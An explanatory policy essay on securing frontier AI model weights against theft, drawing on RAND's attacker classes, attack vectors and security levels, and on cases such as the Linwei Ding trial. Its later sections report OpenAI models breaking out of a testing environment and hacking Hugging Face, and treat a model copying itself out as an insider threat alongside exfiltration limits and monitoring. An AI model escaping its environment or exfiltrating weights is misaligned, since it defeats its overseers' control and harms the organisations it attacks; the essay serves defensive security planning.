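# Security standards for holders of frontier AI models as a nonproliferation measure

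## What is being guarded, and why call its theft proliferation?

A security standard for frontier AI models sets out how the companies and agencies that hold such models must protect them from theft. Frontier models are general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, with capabilities at or near the highest of their time. Interest in these standards comes in large part from a comparison with nuclear weapons. Governments have long tried to keep bomb material from terrorists and from states without nuclear weapons, a policy called nonproliferation. Some researchers now want to treat the most capable AI models similarly. How well the comparison holds depends on what a thief would take.

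### Weights and what goes into them

A thief who stole an AI model would take a file of numbers called weights. A modern model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each weight is the strength of a connection between two units. In training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to correct its mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The trained weights hold whatever the model has learned. Running the finished model, called inference, means passing a question through the network to get an answer, and each answer takes only a tiny fraction of the computing power that training took.

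Training a frontier model costs far more than running one. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (tokens are pieces of words, and a thousand of them make about 750 words). At that rate, the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would pay for a stolen copy to write more than 15 trillion tokens.

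Even the cost of the final training run understates what went into a model's weights, because they also draw on earlier research and experiments. Someone who copies the weights gets the benefit of that work without paying for it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released. At MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, the final runs took about 23% and 12% of this spending. These are rough estimates for three companies, and much of the other spending can't be assigned to any one model.

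According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is the plan of the network the weights fit into. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

### Who holds a copy

The developer is rarely the only company holding a model's weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of chips, points out that inference has to spread over rented chips, shared data centres and distant sites, where the same files sit unchanged through millions of requests. Customers can reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, and *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from the research institute Epoch AI, notes that the developer may lack operational control over the computing power involved. Epoch AI raises this as a question of accounting, but it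 also matters for security, because the copy of the weights sits on machines that another company runs. If the data centre is abroad, the copy is also easier for another government to reach.

Government customers can also be holders. According to *The classified frontier* (2026), an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model. The weights had to be carried by hand because the laboratory's Venado supercomputer runs on a classified, air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. The security of that copy depends on the laboratory, however well OpenAI protects the copies it keeps.

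Outside evaluators, which test models for dangerous abilities, are a borderline case. An evaluator that only sends questions to the developer's computers doesn't hold the weights. Bengio and colleagues mention giving auditors full access before a release as one way to reduce risk. If that access includes a copy of the weights, the auditor becomes a holder too.

### Copying, misuse and leaks

People who speak of a stolen model may mean quite different losses, and a rule that prevents one may do little about another.

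Copying the weights is the most complete loss. The thief can run the model on other machines, unobserved, for as long as they like.

Unauthorised use leaves the weights where they are. Someone with a stolen password or a false identity uses the model on the holder's own computers. This can do serious harm, but the holder may notice and can then cut the intruder off. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which sets out the nonproliferation argument at length, recommends identity checks on customers partly because they let the holder revoke a user's access. Unauthorised users can still copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that American security agencies accuse China-based companies of distillation.

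The methods can also leak: the architecture, the training recipe, and the knowledge of which experiments worked. The talk *Security* gives an example from a neighbouring field, in which a Google engineer left with more than 500 documents on chip design. Someone who learns these methods still has to pay for a training run, but may avoid most of the cost of the experimentation that came before it.

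Proposals for security standards focus on the weights, and RAND explains why. Many researchers and engineers need to know the architecture, and it is simple enough for someone to remember. Much of the training data comes from public sources. The weights are a very large file, and most people who work with a model never need to read all of it, so a developer can put them behind an interface that lets people use the model but makes the weights hard to copy.

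### The argument from nonproliferation

Why should any of this concern a government, beyond the ordinary protection of trade secrets? The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some models give whoever runs them dangerous abilities.
2. Few parties can build such models.
3. Theft of the weights adds a party that can run one, and without safeguards.
4. Therefore, security against theft limits the number of parties with those abilities.

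The evidence for premise 1 has grown. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule this out is weaker evidence than showing it. In April 2026 Anthropic went further and withheld Claude Mythos, the first model it had publicly deemed too high-risk to release. Anthropic was judging its own product, and Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, remarks that the stance could in the long run benefit a firm reportedly preparing to sell shares.

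Premise 2 is mostly about money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Not all of that goes into building models, but no terrorist group could pay even a small part of it, and few governments would.

As for premise 3, a model's safeguards are partly filters around it and partly refusal behavior trained into its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that anyone who downloads an openly available model can trivially switch off the filters and tamper with the model at will, and the same applies to a thief who has the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a thief could distribute the stripped version at scale, so a single theft could give many parties access to it. The premise lacks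 a clear precedent. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

The argument also assumes, without saying so, that a would-be thief has no other quick way to get the same abilities. Epoch AI finds that the best freely downloadable models trail the closed ones by six to seven months in cyber skills. On that evidence, security limits who has the newest abilities, but only for a limited time.

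The sources also disagree about whom to keep out. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping weights out of the reach of terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, but not of the most powerful states. It argues that closing every avenue of espionage could take years and would drive away talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies. It also argues that publicly releasing a model capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival power. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a single theft by a rival could wipe out years of technological advantage and make the race between states more dangerous. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage concedes that protecting against sophisticated state attackers is extremely hard but thinks the weights in particular are worth trying to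 protect.

The choice matters for any standard, because keeping out a terrorist group costs far less than keeping out a major intelligence service. But the two aims are harder to separate than *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges. A state that steals a model becomes another holder, and it may not guard its copy as well as the developer did.

### Weights and fissile material

Fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium used in a bomb's core, is scarce and expensive to make. So are frontier weights, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) therefore compares training a model to enriching uranium. The comparison is weaker when applied to security controls, because nuclear controls depend on uranium being a physical quantity. Governments and exporters track shipments and measure the amount before and after transit, so they can tell if any is missing.

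A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the holder cannot detect the theft by checking that its own copies are still there. If the machine that holds the file has a connection to the outside, the thief can send the copy over it without moving anything physically. The weights of o3 went to Los Alamos in a briefcase only because the laboratory had no such connection. RAND expects the size of frontier models, which run to terabytes, to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent, but this helps only during the transfer.

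The worst problem with stolen weights is recovering them. Police can seize stolen uranium and leave the thief without it. Bengio and colleagues observe that once weights are up for public download, nobody can withdraw every copy, and the same is true of stolen weights that the thief has copied or passed on. A bomb also uses up its material, whereas the same weights can run on thousands of chips at once and keep running.

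*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights. Nuclear weapons science has spread widely without ruining the nonproliferation regime, because a group that knows the science still has to get the fissile material. Someone with published weights and moderate skill can skip the expensive step of training a model. *Superintelligence Strategy* instead compares AI chips to fissile material and weights to secret knowledge, such as instructions for making a bioweapon. This comparison is closer, but someone with instructions still has most of the work to do, while weights are the finished product. Weights are as expensive to produce as fissile material but as easy to move as instructions, so inventories, border checks and recovery achieve little, and almost everything depends on preventing the first theft.

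### The weakest holder

If one theft is enough for proliferation, both the number of holders and the security of the weakest one matter. Brundage says that attackers need to succeed only once and have many possible ways in.

Suppose ten parties hold the same dangerous model, and each has a 3% chance of having a copy stolen in a given year. If a theft from one holder doesn't change the chance of a theft from another, the chance that all ten avoid theft that year is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one theft.

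Now let nine of the holders spend heavily and bring their risk down to 0.5% each, while the tenth, perhaps a new host in a hurry to win customers, stands at 20%:

1 − (0.995⁹ × 0.80) ≈ 0.24

The chance of at least one theft is still about 24%. It would have been 7% if the tenth holder had stayed at 3%, and 5% if all ten were at 0.5%. Nobody can recover a stolen copy, so the risk also builds up over time. At 24% a year, the chance of at least one theft within three years is 55%, assuming the years are also independent.

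Independence is a strong assumption because holders use much of the same software, and one unknown flaw could expose several of them together. But the second result hardly depends on independence. However the thefts are related, the chance of at least one is no lower than the worst holder's own 20% and no higher than the sum of all ten risks, 24.5%. For the ten equal holders the same limits are 3% and 30%, so the 26% figure depends much more on independence. A separate problem is that a thief who gives up on the other nine holders and turns to the tenth raises the tenth's risk above 20%.

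Even if the nine careful holders spent enough to make theft from themselves impossible, the chance of a theft would fall only from 24% to 20%. To lower it further, somebody has to make the tenth holder improve its security or give up its copy, and a voluntary effort by the other nine cannot guarantee either.

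## Who might steal a frontier model, and how?

Anyone who wants to decide which thieves a security standard should keep out needs some way of comparing them.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* provides a widely used scale that sorts attacks by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time, money and infrastructure behind them.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages | Who might do it |
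|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; better hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone; hacker groups on low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, legitimate access | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
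| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state powers such as legal cover and interception | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

Each row gives a rough upper limit. The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while only a handful of operations reach OC5. A developer worried about a rival state therefore has to judge how badly that state wants its model, which may change as soon as the developer announces a breakthrough.

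Insiders are hard to place on this scale. A disgruntled researcher may have no budget and little hacking skill, but can open files that ten outside professionals would need months to reach. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate. The protections only partly overlap, so a company could be well defended against syndicates and still be vulnerable to its own staff.

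### Thirty-eight ways in

To work out how these attackers might reach the weights, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Eighteen of them worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and the rest were government security officials, security specialists from industry and experts on insiders. The researchers collected possible routes from the interviews and the literature, and kept a route if it passed any one of three tests:

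- there was evidence that someone had used it successfully;
- several experts testified to real uses without public evidence;
- most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.

This left 38 routes, or attack vectors, in nine categories. The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). The table counts the vectors that scored 2 or higher (at least about a 20% chance).

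| Category | What it covers | Vectors | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code | Software flaws, from unpatched ones to zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Credentials | Deceived staff, weak or exposed passwords, captured accounts | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Access control | Weaknesses in the encryption or login system itself | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
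| Bypasses | Wrong settings, less protected copies and logins | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI-specific | Flaws in machine-learning software; copying a model through its answers | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Data and networks | Wiretaps, signals leaking from hardware, crossing an air gap | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Physical access | Planted devices, break-ins, military seizure | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
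| Supply chain | Suppliers' equipment, code and inside knowledge | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Human intelligence | Bribery, extortion, planted employees | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| All | | 38 | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |

A stricter cut-off, which counts only vectors with a chance of at least 60%, gives totals of 0, 2, 13, 18 and 29. On either count, no step up the scale adds more vectors than the step from OC2 to OC3. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for a lone professional and 4 for OC3.

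The experts gave amateurs a 40–60% chance of success with three attack vectors: exploiting unpatched software, deceiving staff and using exposed passwords. All three depend more on the holder's carelessness than on the attacker's skill, and the holder can do a lot to prevent them cheaply.

Nine attack vectors get the lowest score, 1, for every class of attacker up to OC3 (RAND's text gives eight, but its table shows nine). They include planting an employee, reading signals that leak from hardware, and staging an armed break-in. A standard aimed only at criminals and terrorists could leave these nine out, which is much of why it would cost less than one aimed at states.

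### How reliable are the scores?

These scores are not probabilities of theft, because an attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several more steps remain. The experts also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic defences, plus any particular defence that the attack vector is meant to beat.

A theft can be much less likely to succeed than any single step in it. If a theft takes three steps, each with an independent 70% chance of success, the whole operation succeeds about 34% of the time. But there may be many attempts. If five attackers each try once, independently and with the same odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%.

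The scores are also judgements, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking, and generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Most also agreed that the answers for the AI-specific vectors were unknown. Their views varied widely on spies, suppliers and physical access, and differed more about OC4 and OC5 than about the weaker classes. The scores are therefore least reliable for the attackers that worry governments most.

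RAND gives several reasons why its scores may be too low, especially for states. Some techniques are probably still secret. A state can also use the same tools and infrastructure against many targets, so the market price of a break-in tool overstates what one more attack costs it. RAND also mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret. A developer whose own government is prepared to use force or covert operations at home would find it much harder to protect its model.

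A later study suggests that research methods are easier to steal than weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, consulted twenty experts, used the same five classes of attacker, and found 44 attack vectors. The experts thought several of these were feasible even for amateurs (OC1), including compromised software components. In the 2024 scores, supply-chain vectors were beyond amateurs. The two studies used different experts and considered different targets, so this change is not good evidence that amateurs have become more capable.

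### What has happened so far

Far fewer cases are publicly documented than the list of vectors might suggest. No confirmed theft of weights seems to have become public in the year since Bengio and colleagues looked for one. Apart from the Meta and Mistral leaks, the closest cases involve documents and source code.

The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to trial evidence summarised in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential AI material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company. Prosecutors said he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's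 technology.

A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. On 20 August a federal judge threw out part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* explains that the judge upheld the trade-secret conviction but acquitted Ding of espionage because the evidence did not prove that he intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing, and in October the US State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

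Subject to appeal, the case therefore established theft by an insider but not an operation by a state. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which helped Ding's defence but is not reassuring about security, since the uploads went on for most of a year. Two thousand pages are far easier to move unnoticed than a frontier model's weights, though, so the case does not show that he could have taken a model as easily.

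Outsiders have also broken into companies that now hold frontier models. RAND lists Google and Microsoft among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. In 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft. Bengio and colleagues point to an intrusion into Microsoft's email. These breaches show that a large security budget doesn't keep everyone out, though they don't show that the intruders could have reached any weights.

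Unauthorised use of a model is different from theft of its weights. Anthropic accuses seven China-based AI labs of using fake accounts and proxy networks to harvest answers from Claude for distillation (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses. If the accusation is right, the labs got something of value without taking the weights, which may be one reason known thefts of weights are so rare.

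### Why the lack of known thefts proves little

How far a clean record should reassure anyone depends on how many thefts would become public. Suppose that, before looking at the record, someone puts the chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model at 20% (the figure is only an illustration). If nine in ten such thefts would come to light, hearing of none should lower the estimate to about 2%. If only one in ten would, it hardly moves:

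(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.18

For states, the second case is probably closer to the truth. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. The thief has good reason to keep quiet, and a company that notices a theft may not want its customers to know.

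Amateurs and criminals are more likely than intelligence services to reveal a theft, by publishing the weights, selling them or demanding a ransom. The public record is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen and released a leading model, but very weak evidence that no intelligence service has stolen one. The record is also short, and the most tempting targets, such as Claude Mythos, may have existed for less time than a skilled intrusion can go unnoticed.

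Strong defences don't convincingly explain the silence either. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* report that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the level of protection meant to stop OC3 attackers, though Anthropic disputes the assessments.

### What AI does to the scale

The five classes measure attackers by people, time and money, and AI changes how much an attacker can do with each. An OC2 hacker works alone for several weeks, while an OC3 team of ten works for several months and so puts in roughly forty times the labour. A lone professional whose AI agents multiplied their output by forty would match that labour without having to pay a team. Yet Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the 2024 definitions unchanged in 2026.

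AI agents can search for software flaws and write convincing messages to staff, but they don't supply money for bribes or a person inside the building, so their extra labour would not make the hacker as capable as a crime syndicate. RAND's scores allow a rough estimate of the difference. If an OC2 attacker is given the OC3 scores in the first five categories of the table, which depend mostly on software and passwords, and keeps its own scores in the other four, the number of vectors with at least a 60% chance of success rises from 2 to 8. A real OC3 attacker has 13. Even 8 may be too high, because some of the OC3 scores may reflect what an insider could do.

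There is already evidence that AI can carry out serious attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts models and data for other developers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). Epoch AI had already expected frontier models to be able to do this, based on expert assessments and tests of hacking skill (Barry, 2026, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*). Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' own analyses indicating that criminals and state-linked groups also use AI tools in their operations.

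The Hugging Face case doesn't show what a weak attacker can do, because OpenAI's models were backed by OpenAI's resources, and ordinary customers get models with safeguards. But if freely downloadable models stay only six to seven months behind in cyber skills, anyone with enough hardware could have comparable hacking ability by early 2027, or somewhat later if the models in the incident were ahead of anything on sale. Holders can use the same AI to find and fix their own flaws first, but this helps only if they install the fixes promptly, and it does little against bribery.

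A model with wide access to its developer's internal systems could also become an insider threat, whether by accident, through tampering, or in pursuit of its own goals.

AI may strengthen the most capable attackers too. Faisal reports that the US National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. In the 2024 scores, exploiting flaws in encryption and authentication was beyond the ability of OC1 and OC2 attackers, and OC5 attackers had about an even chance of success. An attacker who stole those discoveries, or a model able to repeat them, would have a better chance against the next holder they targeted.

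## What does each security level require?

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each of its five classes of attacker. A system at SL3, for example, can "likely thwart" an OC3 operation, such as an attack by a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee. SL5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND attaches no probability to "likely". Its benchmark for each level lists the minimum measures it estimates a system would need. The lists are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also takes every measure listed for SL1 and SL2.

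RAND sorted the measures into levels using the feasibility scores from its list of attack vectors. A measure that counters a vector goes into the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of success using that vector. Protection against signals that leak from hardware, for example, first appears at SL4, since weaker attackers have little chance of reading them. RAND then adjusted the lists in consultation with experts, for instance to add backup defences.

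Many of the measures simply get stricter from one level to the next:

| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | Mostly in a commercial cloud | Servers only, never laptops | A few central stores, on machines with no other use | Isolated setups with a few controlled connections |
| Deadline for security updates on staff devices | Two weeks | 7 days | 2 days if critical | As SL3 |
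| Testing | Yearly internal review | Accredited outside testers | Elite outside team with the source code and staff logins | Outside team with a record against foreign intelligence services |
| Security team | Possibly one person | Someone on call at all hours | At least 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is more | About 100 people |
| Independent layers of defence | No number set | No number set | 2 | 4 |

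### SL1 and SL2: ordinary good practice

SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using a modern cloud provider sensibly. The company encrypts the weights, logs who opens them, and requires staff to confirm password logins with a text message or an app. RAND thinks this stops only the most trivial attackers.

Most of SL2 deals with weaknesses that the experts thought even amateurs could exploit: unpatched software, deceived staff and exposed passwords. Staff log in with a hardware security key, a small device that proves who they are, so a thief who tricks someone into revealing a password still can't get in. The security team sends staff fake phishing messages to find out who needs more training, and the company invites outsiders to report flaws. Little of this is specific to AI. RAND's main worry at this level is that the company will overlook something, such as a service it forgot to protect.

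A researcher might want to find out which parts of her company's one-terabyte model become active when it reads a question about viruses. At SL2 she already has access because she belongs to the development team. She connects from the company's network, touches her security key, copies the weights to another company server, and runs whatever software she likes on them. Nobody has to approve what she does, but the system records it in a log she can't edit.

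This would stop a stranger who has only her password, but not the researcher herself or an intruder who had taken control of her computer while she was logged in. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model but calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

### SL3: using the weights without reading them

At SL3 a company has to assume that one of its own people may be working against it. RAND's main answer is that even authorised staff should never be able to read the weights directly, since anyone who can read a file can copy it. It suggests three ways for them to work instead:

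- Staff use only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. Customers' questions can work like this, with text going in and text coming out. So can some further training, if researchers send numbers in at one end of the model and get numbers back without seeing the weights in between.
- Staff run any code they like on the server that holds the weights, but the server releases very little data, for example less than 1% of the size of the weights in a year.
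- Staff work freely with the weights on machines that have no outside connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

Certifying a function is hard because even one that returns a single weight at a time can expose all of them to someone who runs it repeatedly.

The researcher can no longer use her usual software because, according to RAND, popular tools for studying a model's internals need full access to the weights. She has to either send her code to the server with limited output, which RAND would open to at most 100 people, or go to the isolated room, which it would open to 50. She also has to renew her permission periodically. At least two people have to approve any change she makes to the code that controls access to the weights, and security staff have to review it. Only 20 people can make a full copy of the weights, and each copy needs approval from several people,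 including a senior executive.

RAND's example figures for the limit on output are inconsistent. A server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour releases about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35% of a one-terabyte model, which is well under the suggested 1%. But RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have a gigabyte a month, with up to 50 accounts. Together they could take 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the model.

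The real margin is smaller. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the model's stored size, because a model still works fairly well with its weights rounded to four bits each, and because part of a model may be dangerous on its own. On that assumption, someone who controlled all 50 accounts would have enough in two months. A standard based on these figures would have to cap the total across all accounts, whatever limit it set for each researcher.

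The other SL3 requirements are meant to detect thieves and make theft harder to arrange. The company checks every employee's background and screens those with access to the weights every six months. It also trains staff to report odd behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study which found that in almost 40% of cases ending in conviction, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest. The company uses software to detect unusual traffic, and security staff check samples of what goes in and out. Any supplier whose people, code or services could reach sensitive material has to be as secure as the company.

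Under RAND's SL3, outside testers also get employee logins and the source code, so they can try what a corrupt employee would try.

### SL4: relying on hardware

OC4 attackers can have many zero-days, so at SL4 a company can no longer rely on software at the most critical points. The weights sit on a system that is physically separate from everything else, which can be anything from a single server to a whole data centre. Each connection to the outside goes through simple hardware that can't run arbitrary programs. Monitoring logs travel over a one-way link to a separate network, so an intruder can't edit them afterwards.

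The researcher's connection now offers only the functions for running the model and, if the company needs it, for training. None of them shows her what happens inside. She can write a new function, but nobody can put it into use for at least 24 hours, which gives several colleagues time to see it and block it. The delay protects against an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers and tries to propose and approve a change overnight. If she goes to the machines in person instead, she leaves her phone behind, and guards don't let one or two people in without further approval. An experiment that took an afternoon at SL2 could easily take several days.

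Hardware also limits how much data can leave the whole setup. RAND suggests a cap of perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year, but says the right figure needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At six bytes to a word, all users of that setup together would get about 260 words a second, far too few for a popular chatbot. The holder could run many setups with a cap on each, but a thief with access to several could combine their output. Some of the experts thought these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

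*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes that the holder verify that outgoing text is the model's actual answer, which would leave a thief much less room to hide pieces of the weights in it. This is meant to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years, and so help a holder move from SL3 towards SL4.

Confidential computing is another SL4 measure. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing allows decryption only inside a protected area of the hardware, which generates its own key and never releases it. The area runs only code that the company has audited and signed, and that code can output nothing except the model's answers. An intruder who controlled the rest of the machine would see only encrypted weights.

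RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, but it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. RAND therefore requires it only "when available", and adds that it should resist physical attacks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) reports that makers of commercial AI chips still exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. Memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips also depends on a separate processor. A company that bought standard equipment in early 2026 could therefore only partly meet this SL4 requirement.

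Some of the other measures would change how a company works. People with direct access to the weights must go through a programme like the one the US military uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons. The company must vet its investors and let the security team veto product decisions. Staff can run only software that has passed a strict review. RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail that review because they depend on so much other code.

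RAND doubts that a standard cloud service could provide the isolation that SL4 requires, though a specialised one might. A developer that sells access through three ordinary clouds could bring its own buildings up to SL4 and still have three copies of its model at a lower security level.

### What general security standards leave out

RAND builds on existing standards. SL3 includes the measures in SP 800-171, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. SL4 adds controls comparable to FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the US government's programme for approving cloud services. That tier is for systems where a breach could do severe or catastrophic harm. RAND calls for the controls but doesn't require the certificate.

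These standards cover much of what a model's holder needs, including logins, updates, guards and staff training. They protect the weights less well because they focus on who may open a file. A company could follow SP 800-171 and still give its whole research team copies of the model, because the standard doesn't limit output as a share of a model's size or identify which functions could leak the weights.

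Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the general catalogue of controls that FedRAMP also uses, which makes the gap easier to see. They add physical limits on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights, and chips that can shut out the computer they are plugged into. They also want developers to screen incoming training data for hidden attacks. A holder at SL4 would not find most of these measures in the general catalogue either.

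They also count a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but so far offer no measures specific to it. RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 count only people. If each of those people runs a dozen AI agents under their own login, the number of potential insiders rises without changing that count.

Other attempts to fit general controls to AI have a different purpose. *SAFE-AI*, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, also draws on SP 800-53, but much of it covers poisoned data and hidden flaws in models obtained from others. This is more useful to a buyer of AI than to a developer protecting its own secrets.

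Developers still have no agreed official list of security controls. In 2024, IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* recommended that NIST or an industry body write a detailed catalogue of controls for developers. In August 2026, the American think tank IFP was still asking US agencies to establish consensus guidelines for protecting model weights and to test them in a government facility.

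Even a complete list of requirements for protecting weights would not cover the methods used to make them. An output cap would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who took documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore define five separate levels for research methods, in addition to the levels for weights. A company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its methods, but it could still lose very valuable methods. Their paper cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

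### Judgement in place of measurement

RAND's benchmarks show roughly how much security a set of measures is likely to provide, but they don't specify which models need which level. RAND calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects they will need correction over time.

Nobody has measured how well a system at each level resists attack. No theft of weights has been publicly confirmed, so there is no data for comparing how often thieves succeed at SL2 and at SL3. The levels rest on expert opinion. Experts disagreed little about SL1 and SL2, and only somewhat about the details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, their opinions ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker to the view that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

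The experts also agreed more about which measures belong on the lists than about which ones matter most, so a regulator will have little basis for deciding what to remove when companies complain that the list is too long. For example, some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worth the cost.

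RAND's independent layers of defence are open to a similar doubt. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes that it would hold even after all the others had failed. Suppose that each layer has a 10% chance of failing against a given attack. If the layers really are independent, two of them fail together 1% of the time and four fail together 0.01% of the time, so moving from SL3 to SL4 cuts the risk a hundredfold. Now add a 1% chance that the attacker finds something that defeats every layer at once, such as an administrator who can switch them all off:

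Two layers: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10² ≈ 2.0%

Four layers: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10⁴ ≈ 1.0%

The two extra layers now only halve the risk. RAND has testers attack each layer separately and counts the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. This checks the strength of each layer but is less likely to reveal a weakness they all share, and an inspector who only counts layers won't find it.

### Prescribed controls or outcome goals

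A government that wanted to turn the benchmarks into a binding standard could prescribe the controls, including hardware keys, two approvers, and a limit of 50 people in the isolated room. Or it could set a goal, such as resisting OC3 attackers, and let each holder decide how to meet it.

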